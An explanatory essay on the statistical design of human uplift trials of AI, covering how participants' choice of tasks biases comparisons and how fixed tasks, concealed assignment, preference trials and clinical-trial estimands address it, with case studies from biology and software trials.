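# Handling participants' choice of tasks in human uplift trials of AI

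## What uplift trials measure and where participants choose tasks

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give AI to some participants, or to participants for some of their tasks, withhold it otherwise, and compare the results. The two conditions are called the AI arm and the no-AI arm. The outcome can be anything researchers can score, such as whether a novice keeps human cells alive in a dish or how many hours a programmer spends on a bug. Uplift is the difference that access makes to that outcome.

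An uplift figure means very little unless readers know what the comparison group used, and even a group without AI usually has other help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, describes the common arrangement in safety testing, where the no-AI arm keeps basic internet access. A small laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), followed that pattern, giving one arm ChatGPT o1 plus the internet and the other the internet alone. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot in which every participant had AI. METR gave participants either a newer model or an older one, so the result is the gain from the newer model over the older.

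"Uplift" has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards for these trials, notes that the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to misuse by bad actors, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means improvement from one model version to the next. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use it for any effect of AI access or use on human performance relative to a control group, though they concede that the name is a misnomer because some of the studies find no improvement. Their broad definition is the useful one for questions of method, because it allows uplift to be zero or negative and because the same difficulties arise whether the task is debugging or virology.

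AI developers and governments run these trials to find out whether a model helps people do a task. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with known answers, shows what the model can output, but not whether a person using it gets further, especially in physical work. Language models already beat experts on some written tests of biological knowledge, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, but it was unclear whether they would help a beginner do real laboratory work. Governments worried about biological weapons want to know whether they do. Trials with programmers have a different motive. METR (2026) tracks developers' productivity to help work out how much AI speeds up AI research.

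The proposed guidelines include a sentence that any well-specified result should fit: in this population and on this task, assignment to this form of AI access caused this change in this outcome, compared with this alternative, over this period. The population and task become the hard part to fill in when participants pick their own tasks.

### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Simply comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead about whether AI helps, because the users chose to use it. They may be more motivated than the non-users, or have work that suits the tool, and then they would do better even if the AI contributed nothing.

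Statisticians describe this problem with *potential outcomes*. For each person, write down what would happen without AI and what would happen with it. Here are four invented people who face one optional task:

| Person | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | attempts, succeeds | attempts, succeeds |
| Ben | attempts, fails | attempts, succeeds |
| Chloe | does not attempt | attempts, fails |
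| Dan | does not attempt | does not attempt |

Y(1) is a person's outcome with AI and Y(0) is their outcome without it, where 1 means success and 0 means anything else. The effect of AI on one person is Y(1) − Y(0). This is 1 for Ben and 0 for the other three, so the average effect is a quarter, or 25 percentage points. Calculating this average requires both columns of the table, but no real trial has both, because once Ben has worked with AI, nobody can observe what he would have done without it.

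Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average effect without the missing column. Suppose a researcher draws lots to put two of the four participants in the AI arm. There are six possible draws. If Ana and Ben get AI, both succeed, while Chloe and Dan fail without it, so the difference between the arms is 100 points. If Chloe and Dan get AI, both fail, while Ana succeeds and Ben fails without it, so the difference is minus 50. The other four draws give 50, 50, 0 and 0. The average over all six is 25 points, which is the true effect.

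A single draw with four people can be far off by chance. Larger numbers shrink that error, though uplift trials are often not very large. The median was 110 participants among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the researchers who ran them. Drawing lots also removes systematic bias, which self-selection can introduce at any sample size. If people like Ana and Ben always take up AI and people like Chloe and Dan never do, the comparison gives the same wrong answer of 100 points every time, and recruiting ten thousand more people like them makes that answer more precise without correcting it.

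In general terms, write Z = 1 for assignment to the AI arm and Z = 0 for the other. Because a lot decides Z, Z has no connection with anyone's potential outcomes. The average result in the AI arm therefore estimates what everyone would do with AI, the average in the other arm estimates what everyone would do without it, and

$$E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0] = E[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

Random assignment determines who has access to AI, but not who uses it. In the eight-week trial that Hong and colleagues ran at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, use of the AI models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per person. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also warns that people in the no-AI arm may use commercial AI tools after hours. The equation therefore applies to access as the trial delivered it.

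The other limit causes the problems with task choice. The equation is guaranteed to hold only for the arms as randomized, with every participant included, and not for a subset formed afterwards.

### Randomising people and randomising tasks

Active Site randomised people, giving 77 of its 153 novices AI models and the internet for the whole study and the other 76 the internet only. METR's first trial with programmers randomised tasks instead. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) explains that a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether the developer could use AI on it, so the same developer worked with AI on some tasks and without it on others. The potential outcomes are therefore defined for each task, as the hours it would take with AI and the hours it would take without.

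METR expects a trial that randomises developers to have less statistical power, meaning a smaller chance of detecting a real effect, than one that randomises tasks. Some developers are much faster than others, and a few unusually fast ones in one arm can hide the effect of the AI. Randomising tasks puts every developer in both arms, so those differences largely cancel.

Randomising tasks requires everyone in the trial to be willing to work without AI some of the time, and participants know when they submit a task that they may have to do it without AI. People who dread doing a certain task by hand can simply not submit it. Randomising people instead removes that worry, because a person's arm is the same for every task. But it creates a bigger worry, that of spending the entire study without AI, which METR expects would put off more developers from taking part.

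A simple average over tasks also gives a developer who submits forty tasks ten times the weight of one who submits four. So even if nobody withholds tasks, whose work the average represents depends partly on how many tasks each participant submits.

### Four points at which participants choose

In some trials, researchers bring people into a laboratory, give everyone the same task and time them, which leaves participants little choice. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes laboratory experiments as more tightly controlled and field experiments, which take place in real workplaces, as better at showing how people behave at work. Choosing what to work on is a large part of that behavior, so trials that aim for realism tend to let participants choose some of their tasks. This choice can enter a trial at four points.

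People decide whether to join a trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers were declining to take part in METR's second trial because they did not want to work without AI.

When participants bring their own work, they also decide which tasks to submit. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the developers told METR that they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. A withheld task is one that a participant could have submitted but kept back before the coin flip.

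Developers join the trial and submit tasks before the tasks are randomly assigned, so neither choice can unbalance the arms. The difference between the arms is a fair estimate of AI's effect on the submitted tasks, done by those developers. But these choices limit which tasks and people the estimate applies to. Suppose developers hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to help most, a habit known as selection on expected gain. If their expectations are even roughly right, a reader who applies the estimate to the developers' whole working week will think AI less useful than it is. The reader would make the opposite error if developers held back delicate work that AI handles badly. The submitted tasks alone can't show which of these happened, because the trial has no outcomes for the withheld tasks.

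After assignment, participants decide whether to start the task. Hong and colleagues broke the laboratory work in Active Site's trial into steps and found that a larger share of novices started the tasks in the AI arm than in the internet-only arm.

Participants then decide whether to finish each task. One developer in METR's second trial completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

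By this stage participants know their arm, which can influence what they do. If an analyst then keeps only the attempted or finished tasks, random assignment no longer determines who is in each group. For example, a very large trial might include equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan from the table. In the no-AI arm, the Anas and Bens attempt the task and half of them succeed. In the AI arm, the Anas and Bens all succeed, but the Chloes also attempt the task and fail, so two thirds of those who attempt it succeed. The gain per attempt is about 17 percentage points, while the gain is 50 points for the Anas and Bens and averages 25 points over everybody. The 17-point figure compares Anas and Bens with a mixture of Anas, Bens and Chloes, so it is not the effect of AI on any group of people.

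In symbols, let A(1) be 1 if a person would attempt the task with AI, and A(0) be 1 if the person would attempt it without. The comparison per attempt estimates

$$E[Y(1) \mid A(1)=1] - E[Y(0) \mid A(0)=1].$$

The first average covers people who would attempt the task with AI, and the second covers people who would attempt it without AI. When AI changes who attempts the task, the two groups differ, and the difference between the averages mixes the effect of AI with the differences between the groups.

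This is easier to avoid when the outcome is success than when it is hours. A researcher can count a task that nobody started as "no success" and keep everyone in the analysis, but an unfinished task has no completion time. Leaving such tasks out of the no-AI arm may well remove the ones that were going worst without AI, which makes working without AI look quicker than it was.

Whether people make a decision before or after they are assigned to an arm matters more than what the decision is called. When a trial assigns people to arms before they choose their own tasks, they choose knowing which arm they are in. That choice can make the arms incomparable in the same way as a decision not to start.

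### An invented trial with one optional task

A real analyst has only counts, not the full information in the table of four people. Example A, also invented, has 100 people in each arm and one task that they may attempt or skip.

| | No-AI arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Attempted the task | 40 | 60 |
| Succeeded | 10 | 18 |
| Successes per attempt | 25% | 30% |

The bottom row shows that, among people who attempted the task, the success rate was 25% without AI and 30% with it, a gain of 5 points. But 40 people attempted the task in one arm and 60 in the other. If we treat these counts as coming from a trial so large that chance hardly matters, then access to AI changed who made an attempt. The 5-point gain therefore compares different kinds of people, and doesn't isolate how much AI helps people once they attempt the task.

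The additional attempters might be beginners who had no idea where to start until a chatbot gave them a first step. In that case the AI arm's attempters are less able on average, and 5 points is too low a figure for what AI does for people who would have tried anyway. Or they might be capable people who would not have bothered with a tedious job until AI made it less tedious. Then some of the 5 points reflects their ability, and the figure is too high. The counts are consistent with both explanations, and a larger sample with the same proportions would be too.

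The success rate in a real trial can also depend on the denominator. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed how the 77 members of the Active Site trial's AI arm did on a DNA-cloning task. Sixty requested materials and 12 succeeded, which is 16% of the arm or 20% of those who requested materials. Both percentages are correct, but only the 16% gives a randomized comparison when set against the matching share of the internet arm.

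Several questions could lie behind "did AI help?" in example A, and they need not have the same answer:

1. How much does access to AI change the share of people who succeed? Everybody assigned to an arm counts here, including those who never tried. If AI leads someone to attempt the task and the attempt works, that success is part of the effect.
2. How much does AI change success among the always-attempters, the people who would attempt the task in either arm? This keeps the group fixed, so it is closer to a measure of how much AI helps with the work itself. The difficulty is in finding them. Someone who attempts the task in the AI arm may be an always-attempter, or may be a person who would have left it alone without AI.
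3. How much would AI change success if everyone attempted the task? An employer who hands out work, instead of offering it, might well ask this. The answer depends partly on people who would attempt the task in neither arm, and the trial has no record of how such people perform.

For the equal mix of Anas, Bens, Chloes and Dans, the effect of access is 25 points and the effect among always-attempters is 50. The effect if everyone attempted can't be calculated even from their table, because it doesn't show how Dan would do, or how Chloe would do without AI, if they had to attempt the task.

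## The case for taking the choice of task away from participants

The most direct remedy is to run the trial so that participants don't choose their tasks. An analyst can adjust, reweight or model only the outcomes that the trial recorded, and a task left out of the trial has no recorded outcome.

Take a developer with ten tasks who submits seven and withholds three. AI saves an average of one hour on the seven. If it would have saved nothing on the other three, the average saving over all the work is 0.7 hours per task. If it would have saved ten hours on each of them, the average is 3.7 hours. In general, where s is the share of tasks submitted,

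$$\text{effect on all tasks} = s \times \text{effect on submitted tasks} + (1-s) \times \text{effect on withheld tasks},$$

and the effect on withheld tasks stays blank however many developers take part.

Reweighting, a common correction for unrepresentative samples, counts some observations more heavily so that the sample better resembles the full set of tasks. It can correct a sample with too few database migrations, but not if developers withheld all of them. Even if developers included a few, those are the ones somebody was willing to do without AI, and they are probably not typical. Other methods have to rely on assumptions about the missing tasks, which usually can't be checked against the trial's own data.

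People who run these trials tend to agree. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues, in a study led from the research institute RAND, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies of language models. Several said that analysis after the fact is a valuable addition to good design, but the interviews gave no support for using it as a substitute. This evidence is the opinion of experienced practitioners, and only 16 of the 53 people approached agreed to be interviewed. The interviews did not test whether one design reduces selection more than another.

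The available designs remove different choices:

| Design | Choice it removes | Choice it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks | Which tasks enter the trial | Joining, starting, finishing |
| Random draw from a backlog | Which existing tasks enter | Joining, refusing a drawn task, finishing |
| List locked before assignment | Swapping tasks once the arm is known | Which tasks to list, starting, finishing |
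| Assignment revealed when work starts | Starting a task because of its arm | Which tasks to submit, finishing |
| Randomising whole people | Keeping a particular task away from the coin flip | Joining, starting, finishing |
| Short, paid, supervised sessions | None outright, but skipping and quitting become harder | Joining |
| Preference trial | None outright, but fewer people have reason to refuse | Joining, starting, finishing |

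### Fixed tasks

In a fixed-task trial, the researcher writes the tasks. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes a small one in which 44 people each did two programming tasks, one with the Copilot coding assistant and one without AI. One task used Java's library for encrypted connections, and the other used OAuth, a protocol that lets one application use a person's account on another without the password. Four groups of 11 covered every combination of which task came first and which one had Copilot, so 22 people did each task with AI and 22 without. Nobody could hold back an awkward task, and a fast programmer counted once with AI and once without, but the result covers only two tasks.

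Giving participants a fixed set of tasks doesn't ensure that they start every one. Active Site gave its novices five laboratory tasks, but 17 of the 77 people in the AI arm never requested materials for the cloning task. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that letting participants choose which tasks to attempt at any given time limits what the trial can show about any single task.

They also let people try virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. In the AI arm 69% succeeded at cell culture, against 55% in the internet arm, so AI may have changed the mix of people who reached the later task. Comparing only those who reached it would have the same flaw as the comparison per attempt in example A. The researchers could have removed this requirement by giving every participant healthy cells. They would then have learned more about virus production and less about whether a novice can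 complete the whole sequence.

### How much choice remained in the Scale AI and SecureBio study

Scale AI, a company that supplies and evaluates AI training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used a larger set of fixed tasks. Their study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave novices biology problems from eight benchmarks to solve at a computer. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI from one task to the next. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked in separate groups, with or without AI, and typically did one long task each.

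Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a large gain of about 3.5 times. The paper's summary describes this as "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy they are 5/95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%.

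The ten alternating participants had some choice of task. They picked task labels from a shared spreadsheet that showed their starting condition. A rule sent them to whichever benchmark had the fewest completed tasks, but it didn't determine which question they took from that benchmark. The paper's appendix covers time limits, pay and the number of people per question, but not how participants chose among the labels or whether a label revealed anything about the question. The labels may have been uninformative, since the benchmarks had code names.

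The choice of task matters because participants who alternate between working with and without AI can predict which comes next. Someone who has just worked without AI knows they will have it for the next task, and could save a hard-looking question for then. This would put harder questions in the AI arm and make AI look less useful. Saving easy questions for the AI turns would make it look more useful. Most of these participants earned an hourly wage with no reward for accuracy, so they had little reason to do either.

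For the study's long tasks, the researchers randomly assigned both the task and the condition. On one coding task, which involved breaking up gene fragments, the mean score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. Participants' choice of tasks can't explain that gap, nor can it explain why both groups scored zero on another coding task.

The study dealt well with people who gave up. Participants could stop once they judged that they had made no real progress since their last checkpoint, but they had to record a best guess every 30 minutes and submit a final answer, so even those who quit early received a score. Other trials can easily copy this wherever a partial answer makes sense. It helps less when the outcome is the number of hours a task takes, because a programmer who abandons a bug has no best guess at how long it would have taken to fix.

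### Drawing tasks from real work

A researcher who wants to study people's real work can still control which parts of it enter the trial. Many developers keep a backlog, a running list of bugs and requests that they haven't dealt with. Before any coin flip, the researcher copies the list, draws, say, 20 of 60 entries at random and asks the developer to do those. Tasks that the developer dreads doing by hand should then be about as common in the trial as in the backlog.

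Developers can still refuse tasks that the researcher draws, but the researcher can see what they refused. If a developer turns down three of 20 tasks, the researcher knows that 15% of the sample is missing and has a description of each missing task. When developers choose the tasks themselves, nobody can count the ones they held back without saying so. The researcher can also draw the same number of tasks from each developer, which stops the most prolific submitters from dominating the average.

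A backlog is an imperfect record of work, though. It omits jobs that people finish on the day they arise, and may omit tasks that a developer would consider only with AI. It also accumulates jobs that nobody meant to do. Developers who know that tasks will be drawn from the backlog can tidy it first, so researchers should copy it before inviting them to take part.

A weaker version lets participants write the task list themselves and locks it before assignment. Each task must be described in enough detail that the participant can't later shrink or split it. The analysis then counts every listed task, whether or not anyone did it. Locking stops a participant assigned to the no-AI arm from swapping a difficult task for an easy one, but participants can still leave tasks off the list. It also doesn't make anyone do the work, as METR found with the developer who completed none of the no-AI tasks.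 Lists also become outdated as urgent work comes in, so locking suits a trial of a few days better than one of several months.

Researchers can go further and hide the result of the coin flip until work begins. The developer opens a task, starts a timer and only then finds out whether AI is allowed. Since nobody knows the arm when deciding to start, the decision can't depend on it. A(1) equals A(0) for every task, so a single A will do for both, and the comparison per attempt becomes

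$$E[Y(1) \mid A=1] - E[Y(0) \mid A=1].$$

Both averages now cover the same kind of task, so the difference between them is the effect of AI on the tasks that people start. Under this design, only chance could make the numbers of attempts unequal, as they are in example A.

Medical researchers call the principle *allocation concealment*, which means that the people who decide what enters a trial don't know which arm comes next. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires researchers to document how they achieved it. Concealment fails if participants can guess the next condition. Alternation makes that condition certain, and small blocks can too. If every pair of tasks contains one with AI and one without, a developer who has done the first knows what the second will be. The same guidelines recommend blocked randomisation for trials of fewer than 500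 people, which is sensible for keeping the arms balanced, but the blocks should vary in size when one person receives several assignments.

Hiding the assignment also has drawbacks. Some developers will open a task, see that AI is off and close it again, leaving the trial with an unfinished task instead of an unstarted one. Because people know they have an even chance of working without AI, they may also leave the worst tasks unopened. The comparison stays fair but covers less of their work. If AI makes people willing to start jobs they would otherwise avoid, this design can't detect that.

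### Randomising whole people

When a trial randomises people instead of individual tasks, participants cannot withhold a particular task to keep it from being randomised. But participants who know their arm may still choose tasks that suit it, so this design also needs either fixed tasks or a task list locked before participants learn their arm.

Researchers can also measure an outcome that exists whatever participants choose to do. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates. Among sections of the same course, access cut participation in the online learning system by 0.90 standard deviations, so it clearly changed what students chose to do. Final grades, which don't depend on which exercises a student opened, fell by 0.37 standard deviations. If the researchers had scored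 only the exercises that students completed, the change in participation could have distorted the comparison.

METR's two objections to randomising developers, that more of them would refuse to join and that the trial would have less statistical power, are both serious. The loss of power is easy to underestimate. Suppose n people do m tasks each. Let σ<sub>b</sub>² be the variance between people in their average times and σ<sub>w</sub>² the variance between one person's tasks, and suppose that AI changes every time by the same amount. If each person does half their tasks in each arm, differences in personal speed cancel out, and the variance of the estimated effect is

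$$\frac{4\sigma_w^2}{nm}.$$

Randomising people instead adds 4σ<sub>b</sub>²/n to this, because a fast person now helps only one arm. The variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{m\,\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_w^2}.$$

If each person does ten tasks, and the variance between people is half the variance within them, the trial needs six times as many people for the same precision.

The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when nothing better is known, and using a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. By the standard formula, a trial that randomises people and wants an 80% chance of detecting such an effect needs between about 330 and 590 participants, which is more than most teams could recruit. Active Site's trial had 153. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success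 on the core tasks. Only four of the 77 novices with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the whole core sequence.

Researchers can recover some of the lost precision by giving everyone a task without AI before assignment and comparing each person's later work with that baseline. Refusal to be randomised is harder to fix. Active Site's novices probably stood to lose less by working without AI than programmers who use it all day, but the researchers still excluded anyone who refused randomisation, so the data leave out the people who cared most about which arm they were in.

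One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested using companies' own roll-outs. A company often can't give everyone a new tool at once. If it lets researchers randomise the order, the employees who wait haven't had to volunteer to work without the tool. They may still put off certain jobs until they get it, and so still choose which tasks they do with it.

### Short, paid and supervised sessions

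Participants are much more likely to accept an afternoon without AI than two months, especially if the pay is good. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments for this reason. Supervision also makes it hard for participants to skip the task or use a chatbot unnoticed. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, for example, reports a randomised experiment in which undergraduates learned unfamiliar material in person, with a proctor present.

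Supervising people for longer is expensive. Active Site's 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. They were paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, but 25 still left early or missed too many sessions to meet the attendance threshold.

The form of payment matters as well as the amount. A reward for success gives participants a motive closer to a real one, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it also gives the no-AI arm a reason to cheat. A flat wage tempts participants less to cheat, but they may not try as hard as someone who badly wants the result. Scale AI and SecureBio paid such a wage, at $28 an hour for the written tasks and $50 for the coding tasks.

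Paying participants to work also leads them to attempt tasks they would never have tried otherwise, so the trial estimates the effect of AI when everyone attempts the task. That estimate is of little use to a government that wants to know whether AI will lead more people to try something dangerous.

### Preference trials

Medical researchers sometimes handle strong preferences by letting some participants choose their condition. In the simplest version, people who insist on one condition get it and the researcher randomises everyone else. The trial then has outcomes for the people who would have refused randomisation, but only under the condition they picked, so it can't show what difference the condition made to them.

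A more informative version randomises twice. The first draw decides who may choose between AI and no AI. Everyone else goes into a second draw, which assigns one or the other. Here is an invented trial of 400 people, where the first draw let half of them choose:

| Group | People | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chose AI | 160 | 50% |
| Chose no AI | 40 | 40% |
| Assigned AI | 100 | 48% |
| Assigned no AI | 100 | 24% |

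Among the people who chose, those with AI did only 10 points better. The randomised comparison gives 24 points. The two halves together show more than either does alone. Because the first draw was random, about 80% of the people who had no choice would also have picked AI. Let x be the success rate of such people when they work without it. The no-AI arm contains 80% of them and 20% who prefer to work without AI and succeed 40% of the time, so

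$$0.8x + 0.2 \times 40 = 24,$$

and x is 20. People who want AI therefore succeed 50% of the time with it and 20% without, a gain of 30 points. The same calculation for people who prefer to work without AI gives 40% in both conditions, so they gain nothing. A trial that loses everyone who wants AI would have missed the entire effect.

The calculation assumes that people perform equally well in a condition whether they chose it or had to accept it. That may not be true of a programmer who resents working by hand. Estimates for a small group are also unreliable, since a one-point error in the 48% changes the result for people who prefer no AI by five points. For a developer who wants AI, the design reduces the chance of having to work without it from a half to a quarter, but some will still refuse to take part.

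### What fixed tasks leave out

The main drawback of fixing tasks is a loss of realism. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists short artificial tasks as a threat to applying a result elsewhere. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that if the setting isn't realistic, "who cares about the uplift that's given?"

The problem is worse in security, because an attacker can pick the route on which AI helps most. Another practitioner said that misuse studies have to restrict the routes artificially to study anything at all, and that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. A positive result is easier to use, because if novices do much better with AI on a realistic fixed task, there is at least one route on which AI helps substantially.

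When participants don't choose their tasks, researchers do, and their choice can change the result just as much. Active Site and the Scale AI and SecureBio team both gave novices biology tasks and access to AI models from 2025. Active Site found no significant difference in completing the core laboratory sequence, while the Scale AI and SecureBio team found that accuracy more than tripled. Among other differences, Active Site's tasks required work with real cells, and the other team's took place on a screen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different tasks. It recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning an experiment, troubleshooting, carrying out the physical work and recovering from failure.

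The materials given to participants can also affect how much AI helps. In one virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that described the underlying method. This was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which AI didn't help, and participants averaged 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. The researchers suspect that handing out the paper removed the literature search, where AI might have been most useful. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

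To address narrow coverage, the practitioners proposed building shared task libraries. Several organisations would contribute tasks, so no single team would have to pay for them all, and subject experts and decision-makers would judge beforehand how well each task represents its real-world counterpart. Researchers could then test many more pathways. If they also drew tasks at random from the library, the result would apply to the whole library rather than to one hand-picked task.

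Paskov and colleagues warn that standard tasks may lead researchers to measure what is easy rather than what matters. Sharing tasks also risks letting participants find them online. Some participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early.

A good library of tasks would be more useful to a security team than to an employer, because a security team can learn a lot from one realistic task on which AI makes a large difference. An employer wants an average over the working week, which depends on how often each kind of task comes up, and people with AI may start to choose a different mix of tasks.

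## The case for counting task choice as part of AI's effect

AI may help partly by getting people to start tasks at all, and a trial that makes everyone start the same tasks can't detect this. That is a reason to let participants choose their tasks and to count the consequences as part of AI's effect. On this view, the 20 extra people who attempted the task in example A belong in the result, and an analyst who tries to remove them is answering a different question. Whether this view is right depends on what the trial was meant to estimate, which researchers often leave vague.

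### Deciding what to estimate

Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients stop taking their pills, switch to other drugs or die before the final measurement. Regulators agreed on a way to describe such disruptions in ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline usually known as E9(R1). ICH is the international council that harmonises the technical rules for testing medicines. The guideline's central term is the *estimand*, the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate. Researchers should choose the estimand first, then a method of estimating it, then checks on the method's assumptions. If they work in the opposite order, they end up choosing a question to fit the available data.

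*The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024), a primer for medical researchers, lists five parts of an estimand: the population, the conditions under comparison, the outcome, the way of summarising it and the handling of intercurrent events. For example A, one complete estimand would be the difference between the AI and no-AI arms, among everyone randomised, in the percentage who succeed at the task by the end of the trial, counting anyone who never attempts it as unsuccessful.

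The final clause of that definition deals with an *intercurrent event*, which happens after assignment and affects whether an outcome exists or how to interpret it. Never starting a task is an intercurrent event. Withholding a task happens before assignment, so no method of handling intercurrent events can recover withheld tasks.

A task that a participant never started is different from missing data. If a participant finishes a task and the researcher loses the file, there is a result that the researcher could try to estimate. An unstarted task has no such result, so the researcher has to decide what a non-attempt means before calculating anything.

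That decision is easier for some outcomes than for others. Kahan and colleagues separate events that change the treatment a patient receives from *truncating* events, such as death, after which the outcome doesn't exist. If the outcome is whether a participant succeeded at a task, researchers can record someone who never started it as not succeeding. When the outcome is how many hours the task took or the quality of the finished code, a non-attempt is a truncating event.

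### Five ways to treat a task that nobody started

ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events. Applied to a participant who never starts the task, they lead to different questions:

| Strategy | Question about the person who never started | Answer in example A |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Did this person succeed, whatever happened along the way? | 10% without AI, 18% with AI |
| Composite | Did this person start the task and succeed? | 10% without AI, 18% with AI |
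| Hypothetical | How would this person have done if something had made them start? | Unknown |
| While on treatment | How far did this person get before stopping? | Nothing to measure |
| Principal stratum | Is this someone who would start in either arm, and if so, what does AI change? | Unknown without further assumptions |

A *treatment policy* strategy counts the event as part of what happens when people get the treatment. If an asthma patient takes an extra rescue medicine, the researcher still uses that patient's lung measurement. The strategy requires a measurement to exist, so it works when the outcome is success but not when it is hours.

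A *composite* strategy makes the event part of the outcome. ICH gives the example of a patient stopping a drug because it is toxic, which a researcher can count as "another mode of failure". Researchers can easily treat never starting a task the same way.

Under the *hypothetical* strategy, researchers imagine that the event didn't happen. Kahan and colleagues point out that researchers must describe what would have prevented it, because the answer may depend on that. A person who starts a tedious task for a $50 bonus may give up at the first difficulty, while someone whose manager is waiting for the result may not. Researchers who ask what would have happened if everyone had attempted the task must therefore specify why everyone would have done so, such as for the bonus or the manager. Example A has no data from either situation.

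The *while on treatment* strategy uses only what happened before the event. It suits trials in which patients have many measurements before they die or stop a drug. A participant who abandons a task also leaves some work to score, but one who never starts leaves none. Even when there is work to score, a programmer who quits before the hard part may have made fewer mistakes than one who carried on. If people quit at different rates in the two arms, the arm with more quitters can therefore look better.

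Finally, a *principal stratum* strategy restricts the question to a group defined by what its members would do in both arms, such as the always-attempters. *Using modified intention-to-treat as a principal stratum estimator* (Kahan, White and colleagues, 2023) shows that dropping everyone who didn't start achieves this, provided that nobody's decision to start depends on their arm.

Their example of a justified exclusion is FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways to decide how much fluid patients need during emergency bowel surgery. Surgeons cancelled some operations after randomisation. Excluding those patients is sensible because no surgeon would cancel an operation because of the fluid method. Neither method can help a patient who has no operation, so including them would only dilute the result.

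In an uplift trial, by contrast, participants know whether they have AI, and AI can affect whether they start a task. This evidently happened in example A, which had 40 attempts in one arm and 60 in the other. Equal numbers wouldn't have ruled out an effect, since AI could encourage some people to start and put off just as many others.

### Counting non-attempts as failures in example A

Counting everyone in example A who made no attempt as a failure gives success rates of 10% without AI and 18% with it, a gain of 8 points. In symbols, let S be 1 for a person who both attempted the task and succeeded, and 0 for anyone else. Then

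$$E[S \mid Z=1] - E[S \mid Z=0] = 0.60 \times 0.30 - 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.08.$$

This figure counts everyone in the arm the lottery assigned them to, so interpreting it, unlike the 5-point gain per attempt, requires no assumptions about who the extra attempters were.

Counting task choice as part of AI's effect supports only a narrower claim. The 8 points are the effect of *having access to AI* on the chance that a person gets this task done under the conditions of this trial, not the effect of AI on how well someone performs once they start working.

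### The Active Site trial

Active Site's laboratory trial is an example in which real participants had a lot of choice. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, four hours of training in using language models before randomisation, and 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory. The internet arm worked with AI tools blocked, while the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The scientists who scored the results didn't know which arm a sample came from.

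The five tasks were a pipetting warm-up, cell culture, DNA cloning, production of a harmless virus, and RNA measurement. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, and the main outcome was success at all three. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They could attempt a task as often as they liked, work on several at once and ignore others.

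Participants' choice of tasks was limited. They could leave the warm-up only after reaching an intermediate standard or spending ten days trying, and they could start virus production only after succeeding with cells. RNA measurement was not available until session 23. Participants who spent weeks on cloning also had less time for other tasks.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the success rates for each task, which the table combines with the more precise figures from Hong and colleagues:

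| Outcome | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| DNA cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

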